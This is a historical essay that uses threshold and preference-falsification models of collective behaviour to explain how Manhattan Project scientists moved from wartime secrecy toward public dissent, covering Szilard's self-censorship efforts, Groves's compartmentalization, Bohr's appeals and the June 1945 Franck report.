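# The Atomic Scientists' Movement of 1945 to 1947 as a Cascade of Expert Public Concern

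## How speaking out can spread, and what the Manhattan Project was

The atomic scientists' movement was a political campaign by American scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It was most active from the autumn of 1945 into 1947. Its members warned of nuclear war and pressed for civilian control, under which a civilian body rather than the armed forces would govern atomic energy in the United States, and for international control, under which an international authority would supervise atomic energy in every country. Congress granted most of what they sought on civilian control in the McMahon Act of 1946, but international control was never established. The Federation of American Scientists, which still exists, began as the movement's national organisation.

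The atomic scientists organized surprisingly quickly. Until the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, they had kept one of the largest secrets of the war, some of them for years. About three months later, they had political associations at the Manhattan Project's laboratories and a national federation, and they were lobbying Congress against the May-Johnson bill, the War Department's plan for atomic energy. Perhaps they had worried all along and the end of the war let them say so. Perhaps Hiroshima frightened them. Or perhaps each scientist who spoke made it easier for the next, so that a few early speakers brought in the rest. All three explanations lead to the same outcome, with many scientists lobbying in Washington, so it takes a little theory to see how they differ.

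### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot, where the costs and benefits to each person depend on how many others have already joined. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others he must see acting before the benefits of acting exceed the costs for him. In a riot, the cost of joining falls as the crowd grows because each person is less likely to be arrested. Granovetter calls someone with a threshold of 0, who will act alone, an instigator. Someone who will never join has a threshold of 100 per cent.

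Granovetter's example has 100 people milling about in a square, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins him because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first. The two crowds are identical except for one slightly more cautious person. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

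The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below x, and let r(t) be the share that has acted by step t. Everyone with a threshold at or below r(t) will have acted by the next step, so

r(t+1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. The lurch from one rioter to a hundred does not depend on the neat staircase of thresholds in the example, either. Granovetter and his co-workers also tried 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As they widened the spread of the curve, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. The average threshold was 25 throughout.

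For a scientist, the act is a public warning, and the risks include prosecution and the loss of a job, a security clearance, or the good opinion of colleagues. These risks plausibly shrink when others speak out too. But a threshold does not measure conviction. Granovetter illustrates this with interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law or even much want to, but joined in because hanging back would have lost them status. Conversely, a physicist could be sure that the bomb endangered the world and still have a high threshold, because he had a family to feed or assumed that someone more senior was dealing with it.

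Two of Granovetter's refinements are especially relevant to laboratories. The first is that friends influence people more than strangers do. If 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot, a man with a threshold of 50 per cent stays out. But if he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives each friend double weight, he in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins.

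The second concerns separate groups from one population. Suppose 1 per cent of a city has each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 per cent of those crowds will contain no instigator, and about another 14 per cent will contain one instigator and nobody to follow him. So about half the crowds produce no real riot, though they come from the same city as the others. The same reasoning applies to laboratories. If scientists at one site organised early and scientists at another kept quiet, the quiet ones may have been just as worried. The difference could be due to two or three people who happened to work in one place and not the other.

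### Private views and visible ones

Whether a person's threshold is met depends on what he can see of other people, which may be a poor guide to what they think. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory on this gap. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which defines a private preference as what a person would express in the absence of social pressure, and a public preference as what he conveys to others. Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Concern can be divided in the same way, into private concern, which is what a person believes about a danger whether or not he says it, and expressed concern, which is what he says where others can hear.

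Kuran, in *Now out of Never* (1991), used the distinction to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everybody, including the people who made them. By hiding their dislike of their governments, East Europeans misled each other about the chances of a successful uprising. The governments looked invincible, but public opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear. The atomic scientists fit this only loosely, because a chemist who said nothing about the bomb when the army forbade the subject was not pretending to be content, though to a colleague at another site his silence would look much like contentment.

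Pluralistic ignorance, a term Granovetter takes from the sociologist Robert Merton, is the state in which many people hold a view but each thinks that few others do. Granovetter's example is family planning in a village where early adopters keep quiet because they expect disapproval. Enough people may have adopted it to meet many of their neighbours' thresholds for doing the same, but the neighbours cannot see this and do nothing. Similarly, nearly everyone in a group can be privately concerned while almost no one says so.

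Common knowledge is the opposite state, in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, knows that they know he knows it, and so on. Suppose three physicists would each sign a letter to the President, but only if all three sign. Each has heard privately that the other two are worried. The first still can't tell whether the second has heard about the third. If the second hasn't, he won't sign, and the first man's name may stand nearly alone. A single meeting where all three speak up in front of each other solves this problem, even though nobody learns anything new about anybody's opinion. The problem arises with joint statements and founding meetings, where people have to commit together, but not in Granovetter's square, where people join one after another and each looks only at those who have already joined. Petitions and meetings can therefore change behaviour even when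 the participants have already heard every argument in them.

### Telling a cascade from a common shock

Public warnings can multiply for at least four reasons. Private concern may grow because people learn something new or finally think it through. Speaking may become easier, for example because a rule lapses or a war ends, and this lowers thresholds even though nobody has changed his mind about the danger. There may be a cascade in the strict sense, in which thresholds stay the same but each new visible speaker brings others to theirs. Finally, a common shock may move many people at once, each independently of the others. Granovetter quotes Max Weber's standard example, in which people on a street put up their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain, not because they are copying each other.

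In practice these are hard to separate. On a single day, the news of Hiroshima showed every scientist in the country what the bomb could do and made its existence a permissible subject. A shock can also start a cascade. In the second of Granovetter's crowds, where only one person riots, lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would lead all 100 to riot. From outside, a tiny shock followed by a cascade could look like a very large shock.

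Granovetter says that if most thresholds lie at 0 or 100 per cent, people's actions hardly depend on each other and his model is "in effect, falsified". So we need to know whether the scientists who spoke in the autumn of 1945 would have done so had their colleagues kept quiet. The order in which they spoke is not enough by itself to show this. One can always give the first speaker a threshold of 0 and the tenth a threshold of 9, so the model will fit any sequence, even one in which people act independently, as when they open umbrellas in the rain. Granovetter calls this way of inferring thresholds tautological.

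Avoiding this circular reasoning requires evidence about thresholds that does not come from the order in which people acted. Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how a woman's background related to her place in the order, then forecast adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods where background explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better where it explained more than half. However, Granovetter cautions that some of the background facts must date from after the adoptions they were supposed to predict. Historians of 1945 have to work with letters, minutes and dates, so their tests are rougher than Dozier's.

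| Evidence | What a cascade would leave behind | What a common shock would leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Groups form in sequence, the later ones after hearing of the earlier | Groups form soon after the event, whether or not they have heard of each other |
| People cut off from other speakers | They know of the event and stay quiet | They speak as readily as anyone else |
| Reasons in letters and minutes of the time | Who else has signed or organised | The event itself |
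| Warnings before the event | Early speakers win followers without any fresh news | Early speakers stay isolated until the event |

The evidence about isolated people is probably the most telling, but it is usually the hardest to find, because people in one profession tend to hear about each other. The reasons people wrote down are weaker evidence, since few will admit that they waited for others to speak first. If speaking suddenly became less risky, the result would look like a common shock on nearly every line of the table, because people would all start talking soon after the army lifted a ban. Older private material can distinguish a lifted ban from a new fear. For example, a worried memorandum from 1944 shows that its author was already worried before August 1945.

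### The project and its sites

The Manhattan Project was the United States Army programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian participation. It grew out of a fear that Germany would build one first. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei split in two when neutrons strike them. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. An unchecked chain reaction would cause an enormous explosion. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) describes how refugee physicists, including the Hungarian Leo Szilard, thought it was their responsibility to alert Americans to the danger of a German bomb. Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft the letter that brought the matter to President Roosevelt's attention in October 1939.

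Most of the work went into obtaining the explosive. The only part of natural uranium that could be used was uranium-235, about 1 part in 140, and separating it from the rest was a huge industrial task. The alternative was plutonium, a new element that forms inside a nuclear reactor, which the scientists called a "pile".

Early work on both problems took place at universities. At Columbia, in New York, Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi studied chain reactions while John Dunning's group established which form of uranium mattered. At Berkeley, in California, Ernest Lawrence ran the Radiation Laboratory and its cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Arthur Compton led work on piles and plutonium at the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, a name chosen as a cover. The army then built up three sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, had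 the plants that separated uranium, an experimental pile and, from August 1943, the district's headquarters. Hanford, in Washington State, had the large piles that made plutonium. At Los Alamos, on a mesa in New Mexico, staff designed and assembled the bombs under J. Robert Oppenheimer.

At its peak the project employed nearly 130,000 people, but very few of them knew enough to warn anyone about it. At Oak Ridge, young women fresh from high school watched the dials of the separation machines without knowing what the machines were for. Officials gave workers at that plant a plausible but false account of the process, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history from the National Counterintelligence Center. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* notes that senior scientists, by contrast, generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. The people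 who could have spoken out were therefore a small, highly educated group, many of whom had known each other before the war.

Civilian science agencies ran the uranium work until 1942, when their leaders handed it to the army, partly because they thought the army could best keep it secret. Brigadier General Leslie Groves, later a major general, commanded the project from that year until 1946 and took personal control of its security. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he first planned to make the Los Alamos staff army officers, but gave up the plan because many of the physicists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected strongly. These physicists were in a stronger position than they would be after joining, because they could still refuse to come.

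### The rules of secrecy

"Compartmentalization of knowledge, to me, was the very heart of security", Groves wrote after the war. The regulations allowed a person only the classified information his job required. They told managers to divide employees into small teams that did not discuss their work with one another. The rules were stricter between sites. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could share. The agreement, described by the National Counterintelligence Center, named the individuals who could exchange information and excluded whole subjects, including production piles, weapons and timetables. The most sensitive questions could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum.

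Scientists could talk more freely inside Los Alamos. A memorandum reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* shows that Oppenheimer sought a compromise between the open exchange most of his scientists wanted and the strict division Groves wanted. This led to a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, and the two men agreed to admit scientists but not technicians.

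Groves meant these rules to protect the bomb and to keep people at their work. They also made it hard for a chemist in Chicago to learn what a physicist in Los Alamos thought about using the weapon. This separation could easily produce pluralistic ignorance between sites, though much less easily within one. Even inside a laboratory, a careful person had reason to watch what they said. Groves placed undercover agents in offices, laboratories and plants, and surveillance squads followed suspects while posing as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers. From December 1943, censors read all personal mail at Los Alamos, and the residents knew it.

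There was also little audience outside the project. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster to print or air nothing about atomic energy, and its list of words to avoid included uranium, plutonium and even ytterbium. Compliance was voluntary, and a few stories got out, but officials quickly had them withdrawn. Congress knew almost nothing. Three House leaders learned about the project in February 1944 and four senators that June, because the army needed money. For the rest of that year, those leaders kept the project secret from nearly all their colleagues.

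The scientists did complain about the secrecy itself. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month because he could not accept the policy. Szilard later told Congress that without compartmentalization the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier. Compton and Oppenheimer raised milder objections through official channels. By early 1944 most people on the project had resigned themselves to the rules, and in September 1945 James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, conceded that the army had been right to insist on them, though at a "stiff price" in wasted talent. These objections concerned speed and efficiency, but they show that some scientists were willing to challenge the army over how it ran the project, at least when the dispute was about getting the bomb built sooner.

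The penalties for disclosure were milder in practice than the security apparatus suggests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, which draws on the project's declassified history, security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leakage from September 1943 on, and took corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling secrets. Offenders on the staff usually got a reprimand, a reminder that the Espionage Act might apply to them, and a warning not to do it again. Suspected spies fared worse. At Berkeley, the laboratory dismissed them, and the army drafted those it could and posted them where it could watch them. A scientist thinking of going to a newspaper could not be sure which treatment he would get.

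Fear of punishment was a secondary reason for people on the project to keep quiet. The project's historians emphasize patriotism, loyalty to the men at the front, and the wish to deny the enemy information and keep the advantage of surprise. Several of these reasons no longer applied once the bomb was used on 6 August 1945 and the fighting stopped later that month, though the Espionage Act stayed in force.

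## Private worry under wartime secrecy, 1939 to May 1945

Physicists began to impose secrecy on atomic research about two years before the army took over the project. The campaign started with Szilard, who had been looking for a way to set off a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. By 1935 he was urging British physicists to share dangerous results only with a small circle of colleagues. They found secrecy in science alien, and they thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. Most of what follows about his campaign comes from Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history that draws on letters and cables of the time and on later recollections.

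### Physicists censor themselves

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Fermi to help keep work on it secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He doubted that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction and thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, whereas Szilard thought it was to assume the worst. In early February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work on fission, that a bomb might be possible and would be extremely dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Joliot also received a letter from Fermi, who described his own fission research but did not mention secrecy.

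By mid-March the Columbia physicists had estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, so a chain reaction looked just possible. German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia the same week. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to withhold the results. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality but, as Szilard remembered it, he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

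Szilard's friends then contacted physicists they knew in Europe. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Hans Halban, a friend on Joliot's team, and Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in England. They proposed that authors keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, then visiting the United States, doubted that anyone could keep such a secret from military experts but agreed to the plan. A rival group in Washington also agreed, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

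Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, thought a bomb was many years off, and believed that an American news service had already revealed the main facts. He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and if others broke it, the French would lose the credit and perhaps the money for their work on nuclear power. As far as they knew, the idea came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr would have made the proposal more plausible.

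Keeping quiet therefore had thresholds too, because a physicist who withheld his results while others published gave up the credit and protected nobody. Joliot couldn't see how many people had already agreed, and neither could George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia. Pegram concluded that secrecy was hopeless, unaware of how much agreement Szilard's friends had won everywhere except France, and the Columbia papers went to print. In April the French published their own estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

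Szilard tried again in 1940, withholding his own paper on reactors and persuading Herbert Anderson, a Columbia graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis. The government committee that Einstein's letter had helped to create would do nothing, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Then Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure and Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side. Keeping the figure secret may have mattered a great deal, because German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave it up, and spent the war short of the rare material they chose instead.

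In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step on the route to plutonium, and fission researchers as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, whom Szilard and Wigner had alerted, was by then on a National Research Council committee on publications. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee would pass sensitive papers to a few people and eventually publish them with their original dates. Within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission, long before the country entered the war.

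Breit's plan closely resembled the one that had failed fourteen months earlier. Ernest Lawrence wrote to him that he would have opposed it six months before, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". German troops were then pursuing what was left of the French army. Lawrence's change of mind looks like a response to a common shock, since he mentioned the war and not how many colleagues had signed up. But Breit had come to the idea through Szilard and Wigner, so personal persuasion also played a part. Breit also had the backing of an official committee, which Szilard never had.

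In Grace (2014), *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein traces the army's secrecy back to this arrangement. Individual self-censorship grew into screening by journals, then civilian government secrecy, and by 1943 military secrecy. The physicists who started the self-censorship expected it to be temporary.

### The German bomb as a reason for silence

Fear of a German bomb justified both the research and its secrecy. Keeping results from Germany would slow its scientists down, and an American bomb would let the Allies retaliate if Germany built one anyway. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, recalled that until recently the scientists had feared an atomic attack to which a counterattack might be the only defence. While that fear lasted, a scientist who dreaded the bomb had good reason to say nothing in public, even if it had been common knowledge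 that his colleagues felt the same way.

The fear of a German bomb lasted longer than it needed to, partly because of the secrecy. British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get one, according to a 1994 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They made no great effort to tell their American counterparts, who didn't accept what they did hear. Groves was not convinced until about the beginning of December 1944. The historian Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, writes that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working, and that it is unclear when they heard it or how many did.

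*Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers 2002) describes how many of the project's scientists also began to worry about an arms race after the war, with nuclear weapons spreading around the world. While fear of Germany had been a reason to keep quiet, this new fear was a reason to tell someone, preferably before the bomb was ready.

### Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill

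Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, learned in England how far the project had come, and took his worry to Roosevelt. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) preserves his argument as he made it at the time, in long passages from the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944. Without an agreement on control, he warned, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He thought no customary form of inspection would be enough. Countries would have to open their industry and military preparations to one another, and they would do so only if they trusted each other and got security in return. He therefore wanted to approach the other allies early, while the approach could still look like friendly advice. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he warned that an offer might look like coercion if the Americans waited until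 preparations for an arms race were well advanced.

Bohr worked through personal contacts. Sir John Anderson, the British minister in charge of the uranium project, supported him and raised the matter with Churchill. In Washington, Bohr talked to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and an old acquaintance. Frankfurter spoke to Roosevelt early in 1944 and brought back a word of encouragement for Bohr to take to London. Bohr met Churchill there, in a meeting that the historian Farmelo dates to May 1944 and calls a disaster. Oppenheimer described it in lectures of 1963 and 1964 that The New York Review of Books published. In his account, Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, began bickering, and Bohr, a poor talker on such occasions, could hardly get a word in. Bohr followed the meeting with a letter, but Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

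Roosevelt talked with Bohr at length in August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged. About three weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and initialled a short agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* ("tube alloys" was the British code name for the project). They rejected the suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb with a view to international control, and said that "after mature consideration" they might use it against Japan. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The official American text, printed with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, replaces the clause about Bohr with a row of dots. Churchill himself wrote more harshly that Bohr "ought to be confined", or at least made to see how close he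 was to "mortal crimes". *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) quotes these words from the historian Martin Sherwin.

Oppenheimer thought the two leaders had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a private approach to Stalin and only then a public explanation. A document written that same week supports him. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the government's wartime research agency, met Roosevelt and Cherwell on 22 September and summarised the talk in Bush (1944), *Bush's Memo of Conference*. He believed Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would maintain through joint control of the bomb. This is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written.

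Yet Bush's hopes were much nearer to Bohr's. He told the President that he expected free publication of the science after the war and hoped that the Russians would take part. He also thought that too close a partnership with Britain could damage relations with Russia, but he kept that to himself because Cherwell was in the room. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and his deputy on the project, had just sent their own memorandum on the subject to the Secretary of War. So several well-placed people, all with clearance, were worrying about an arms race in the same month, and at least one of them had little idea what another thought, which is a small case of pluralistic ignorance.

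Bush told Conant the next day, in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), that he and Groves did not think Bohr would give much away. But Oppenheimer says the suspicion ended Bohr's contact with the President. Bohr's second memorandum may never have reached Roosevelt, who died on 12 April 1945. When Einstein heard of the failure, he suggested that he and Bohr write to leading scientists they knew in the key countries. According to Byers, Bohr replied that they should respect wartime security.

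### Chicago and Los Alamos in the last winter of the war

By late 1944 the Met Lab had solved most of its main problems, and its scientists had time to think about what would come next, including whether they would have jobs. Zay Jeffries, a General Electric metallurgist who advised the laboratory, chaired a committee on the future of the field, with Fermi and Franck among its members. The committee reported to Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director. Its report of November 1944, the "Prospectus on Nucleonics", dealt mostly with research and industry, but it also warned that the United States could not stay safe by keeping its knowledge secret, and it called for an international body with police powers over atomic energy. The report remained secret and had no visible effect on policy, but it put the fear of an arms race in writing nine months before Hiroshima.

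Los Alamos was racing to assemble the bombs, and Byers writes that few people there asked whether they should go on once Germany was close to defeat. She cites an interview the physicist Richard Feynman gave shortly before his death, in which he said that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, did leave, sailing for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He had joined the project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb, and he says he asked to go when he learned that the Germans had abandoned theirs. Rotblat (1985) first told the story publicly in *Leaving the bomb project*. In the extract reproduced as *Rotblat Account*, he also recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Bohr often came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the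 BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he foresaw.

Rotblat's motives may have been more mixed than this. He wrote that he had left out "extraneous personal elements" that had some importance. According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that he was pushed out. French scientists on the project wanted to go home to Paris and see Joliot, by then a known Communist. The resulting quarrel gave James Chadwick, the head of the British team, a reason to drop members who were not British. Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after Groves's remark, so the news about Germany is more likely to have prompted him to leave. His later interviews are consistent with this.

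Rotblat's colleagues did not learn why he left. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos confronted Chadwick with a thick file that made Rotblat out to be a Soviet spy. The chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat talked to colleagues, both before he left and long afterwards, about why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists wanted to leave any debate about its use until after the test. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking an individual stand would hurt their careers. This last group had private concern and a threshold above zero, and a colleague who resigned openly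 over the bomb might have moved one or two of them, but Rotblat appeared to be going home to look for his wife. He thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Robert Wilson, a young physicist who led a research division at Los Alamos, called a meeting to discuss the impact of "the gadget", as the staff called the bomb, on civilization. Oppenheimer warned him that it could get him into trouble with the security officers, but attended anyway. According to Wilson's account decades later, Oppenheimer argued that the world had to know about the bomb before it set up the United Nations, whose founding conference was due in April 1945, and that if the war ended with the weapon still secret, countries would fight the next war with it. Wilson and others went back to work persuaded that finishing the bomb was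 the best way to prevent its future use. Participants disagree about the meeting's date and size, and the exact words are lost. But if Wilson's account is even roughly right, the meeting was the kind of open discussion that can create common knowledge, and it made people more willing to keep working on the bomb.

Bohr seems to have had a similar effect. Oppenheimer said in *The New York Review of Books* that many at Los Alamos "were not free of misgiving" and that Bohr made the work seem hopeful. Wellerstein's *What Bohr told Beria* (2012) calls Bohr a "father confessor" to the physicists there.

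Secrecy alone therefore cannot easily explain the contrast with Chicago, since scientists at Los Alamos could talk about their work more freely than Groves liked. Workload is the obvious explanation, and Feynman's regret fits it. But the people also differed. Chicago had Szilard, who had been raising alarms for a decade, while at Los Alamos the two men the others most admired were both telling them that the bomb could do some good. Comparing only two sites cannot show how much each of these factors mattered.

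### Two approaches from Chicago in the spring of 1945

Franck had joined the Met Lab on the condition that, if the United States came close to having a bomb before anyone else did, he could put his views on its use to someone at a high level of government. In April 1945 Compton took him to Washington to see Henry Wallace, the former Vice President, who was now Secretary of Commerce. Franck brought a memorandum in which he argued that statesmen were planning the peace without knowing the fact that would matter most to it, and that the men who did know were forbidden to tell them. The scientists' oath of secrecy had come into conflict with their consciences as citizens. He was asking for the government to hear its own scientists, not for permission to go to the newspapers. The visit changed nothing, and two months later he chaired the committee that wrote the Franck report.

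Szilard went around his superiors, as he often did. In March he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, which Byers quotes at length. He argued that officials were considering the bomb mostly as a weapon for the present war, although its role in later years would be far more important and might leave the United States worse off. He warned that an enemy could attack without aircraft by smuggling bombs in along the coast, driving them into the cities by truck, and setting them off later. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt to get Szilard an appointment, but the letter was still unopened on the President's desk when Roosevelt died.

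Szilard then tried to reach Truman through an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City. The White House sent him to James Byrnes, whom Truman had chosen as his next Secretary of State, and they met in late May. Harold Urey, a Columbia chemist, and Walter Bartky, a Met Lab administrator, came too. Szilard handed over his memorandum and tried to discuss an international agreement. By Szilard's account, Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought that American possession of the bomb "would render the Russians more manageable". Afterwards Szilard told his companions that the world would be better off if he had been born in America and become Secretary of State, and Byrnes had been born in Hungary and become a physicist. The memorandum dates from March 1945, but this description of the conversation comes from an interview Szilard gave in 1960, when he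 had reason to remember Byrnes as having missed the point.

### Who knew that others were worried

Pluralistic ignorance requires people to be wrong about what their colleagues think, so the fact that all of these warnings stayed out of public view isn't enough to show it. In his open letter of 1950, Bohr wrote that everyone on the project was "of course, conscious of the serious problems" it would create. If everyone also knew this about everyone else, there was no pluralistic ignorance, and the scientists kept quiet in public because of the war and the secrecy rules. But Bohr was writing in retrospect, in an appeal to the United Nations, and his claim cannot be true of the tens of thousands of workers who had no idea what they were making. It is also hard to reconcile with Rotblat's recollection that most of the scientists were not bothered.

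Better evidence comes from Chicago. John Simpson, a young physicist at the Met Lab, later recalled that he and others began to think seriously about the bomb's consequences in 1944, unaware that Franck, Szilard and other senior people were already discussing the same questions. The younger scientists organised seminars despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes, and later joined forces with the senior group. Byers takes this from an article Simpson published in 1981, so it is also a memory, but it is specific and does not make him look especially good. It means that two groups in the laboratory where dissent was strongest had the same worry without knowing it. Friends knew each other's views, but juniors and seniors did not, and probably neither did scientists at different sites, where the rules on contact were stricter.

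The people in charge could misjudge the scientists as well. In September 1944 Bush told Roosevelt about a group of "somewhat disgruntled" physicists who had gone to outsiders, including the President's wife, but said he had seen no recent sign of them doing it again. On 27 March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves recorded that he had heard no such rumours, though Szilard was writing his memorandum to Roosevelt that month.

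## Dissent inside the project, June to August 1945

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Met Lab sent Washington a sixteen-page report against using the bomb on Japan without warning. Eleven weeks earlier, Groves had said he had heard no rumours of flinching. By then the government at last seemed to be listening. That spring the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy, with a Scientific Panel of four project leaders: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. On 31 May the Committee agreed to let the four tell their colleagues that it existed, and on 2 June Compton briefed the Met Lab.

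It is unclear how much Compton told the scientists. On 1 June the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that Compton passed this on, but Byers thinks he mentioned the Committee and left out its recommendation. The scientists' report fits Byers's account better, because they wrote as if the question were still open. If she is right, they were arguing, without knowing it, against a recommendation the Committee had made ten days earlier.

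### The Franck report

Franck chaired the group. The other members were Szilard, Glenn Seaborg, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, J. C. Stearns and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the text and later edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Rabinowitch credited Franck and Szilard with the text's emphasis on not using the bomb.

*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by explaining why scientists were writing about politics. They claimed no authority on international policy, but they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind did not know about. They wrote that science had often supplied a defence against the weapons it produced, but that they could not promise one this time, so protection would have to come from political organisation. The report then examined how the United States might hope to stay safe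 without an international agreement.

The Franck Report argued that secrecy would fail within a few years. British scientists knew the basic science as well as the Americans did, the French could catch up quickly, and Soviet scientists had understood the main facts by 1940. After the war, the project's own staff would scatter to universities and continue working on related problems. The report argued that cornering the uranium supply would fail too, because although Western countries controlled the largest known deposits, Czechoslovakia had old mines and a country as big as the Soviet Union very probably had large reserves.

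The United States could also try to build more and better bombs than anyone else. The committee thought that this would not prevent a surprise attack and might provoke one, since a rival who expected to be outnumbered would be tempted to strike first. He could hide the bombs in American cities beforehand, as Szilard had warned in March. A bomb with 20 kilograms of explosive material and the force of 20,000 tons of TNT might destroy three square miles. Ten tons of material would make roughly 500 such bombs, enough for 1,500 square miles if none failed or overlapped. The committee claimed only 500 square miles "upwards", which was already enough to cripple the country. The one defence they could see was to move industry and people out of the big cities, and they admitted how hard that would be. (They also gave the area of the United States as six million square miles, about double the true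 figure.)

The Franck Report of 11 June 1945 predicted that bombs as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT were about ten years away. The bomb the army tested in New Mexico five weeks later was already that powerful. The mistake was probably due to Groves's limits on what Chicago could learn from Los Alamos. It affected the report's argument, which relied partly on doubt that the first bombs would be powerful enough to make Japan give in.

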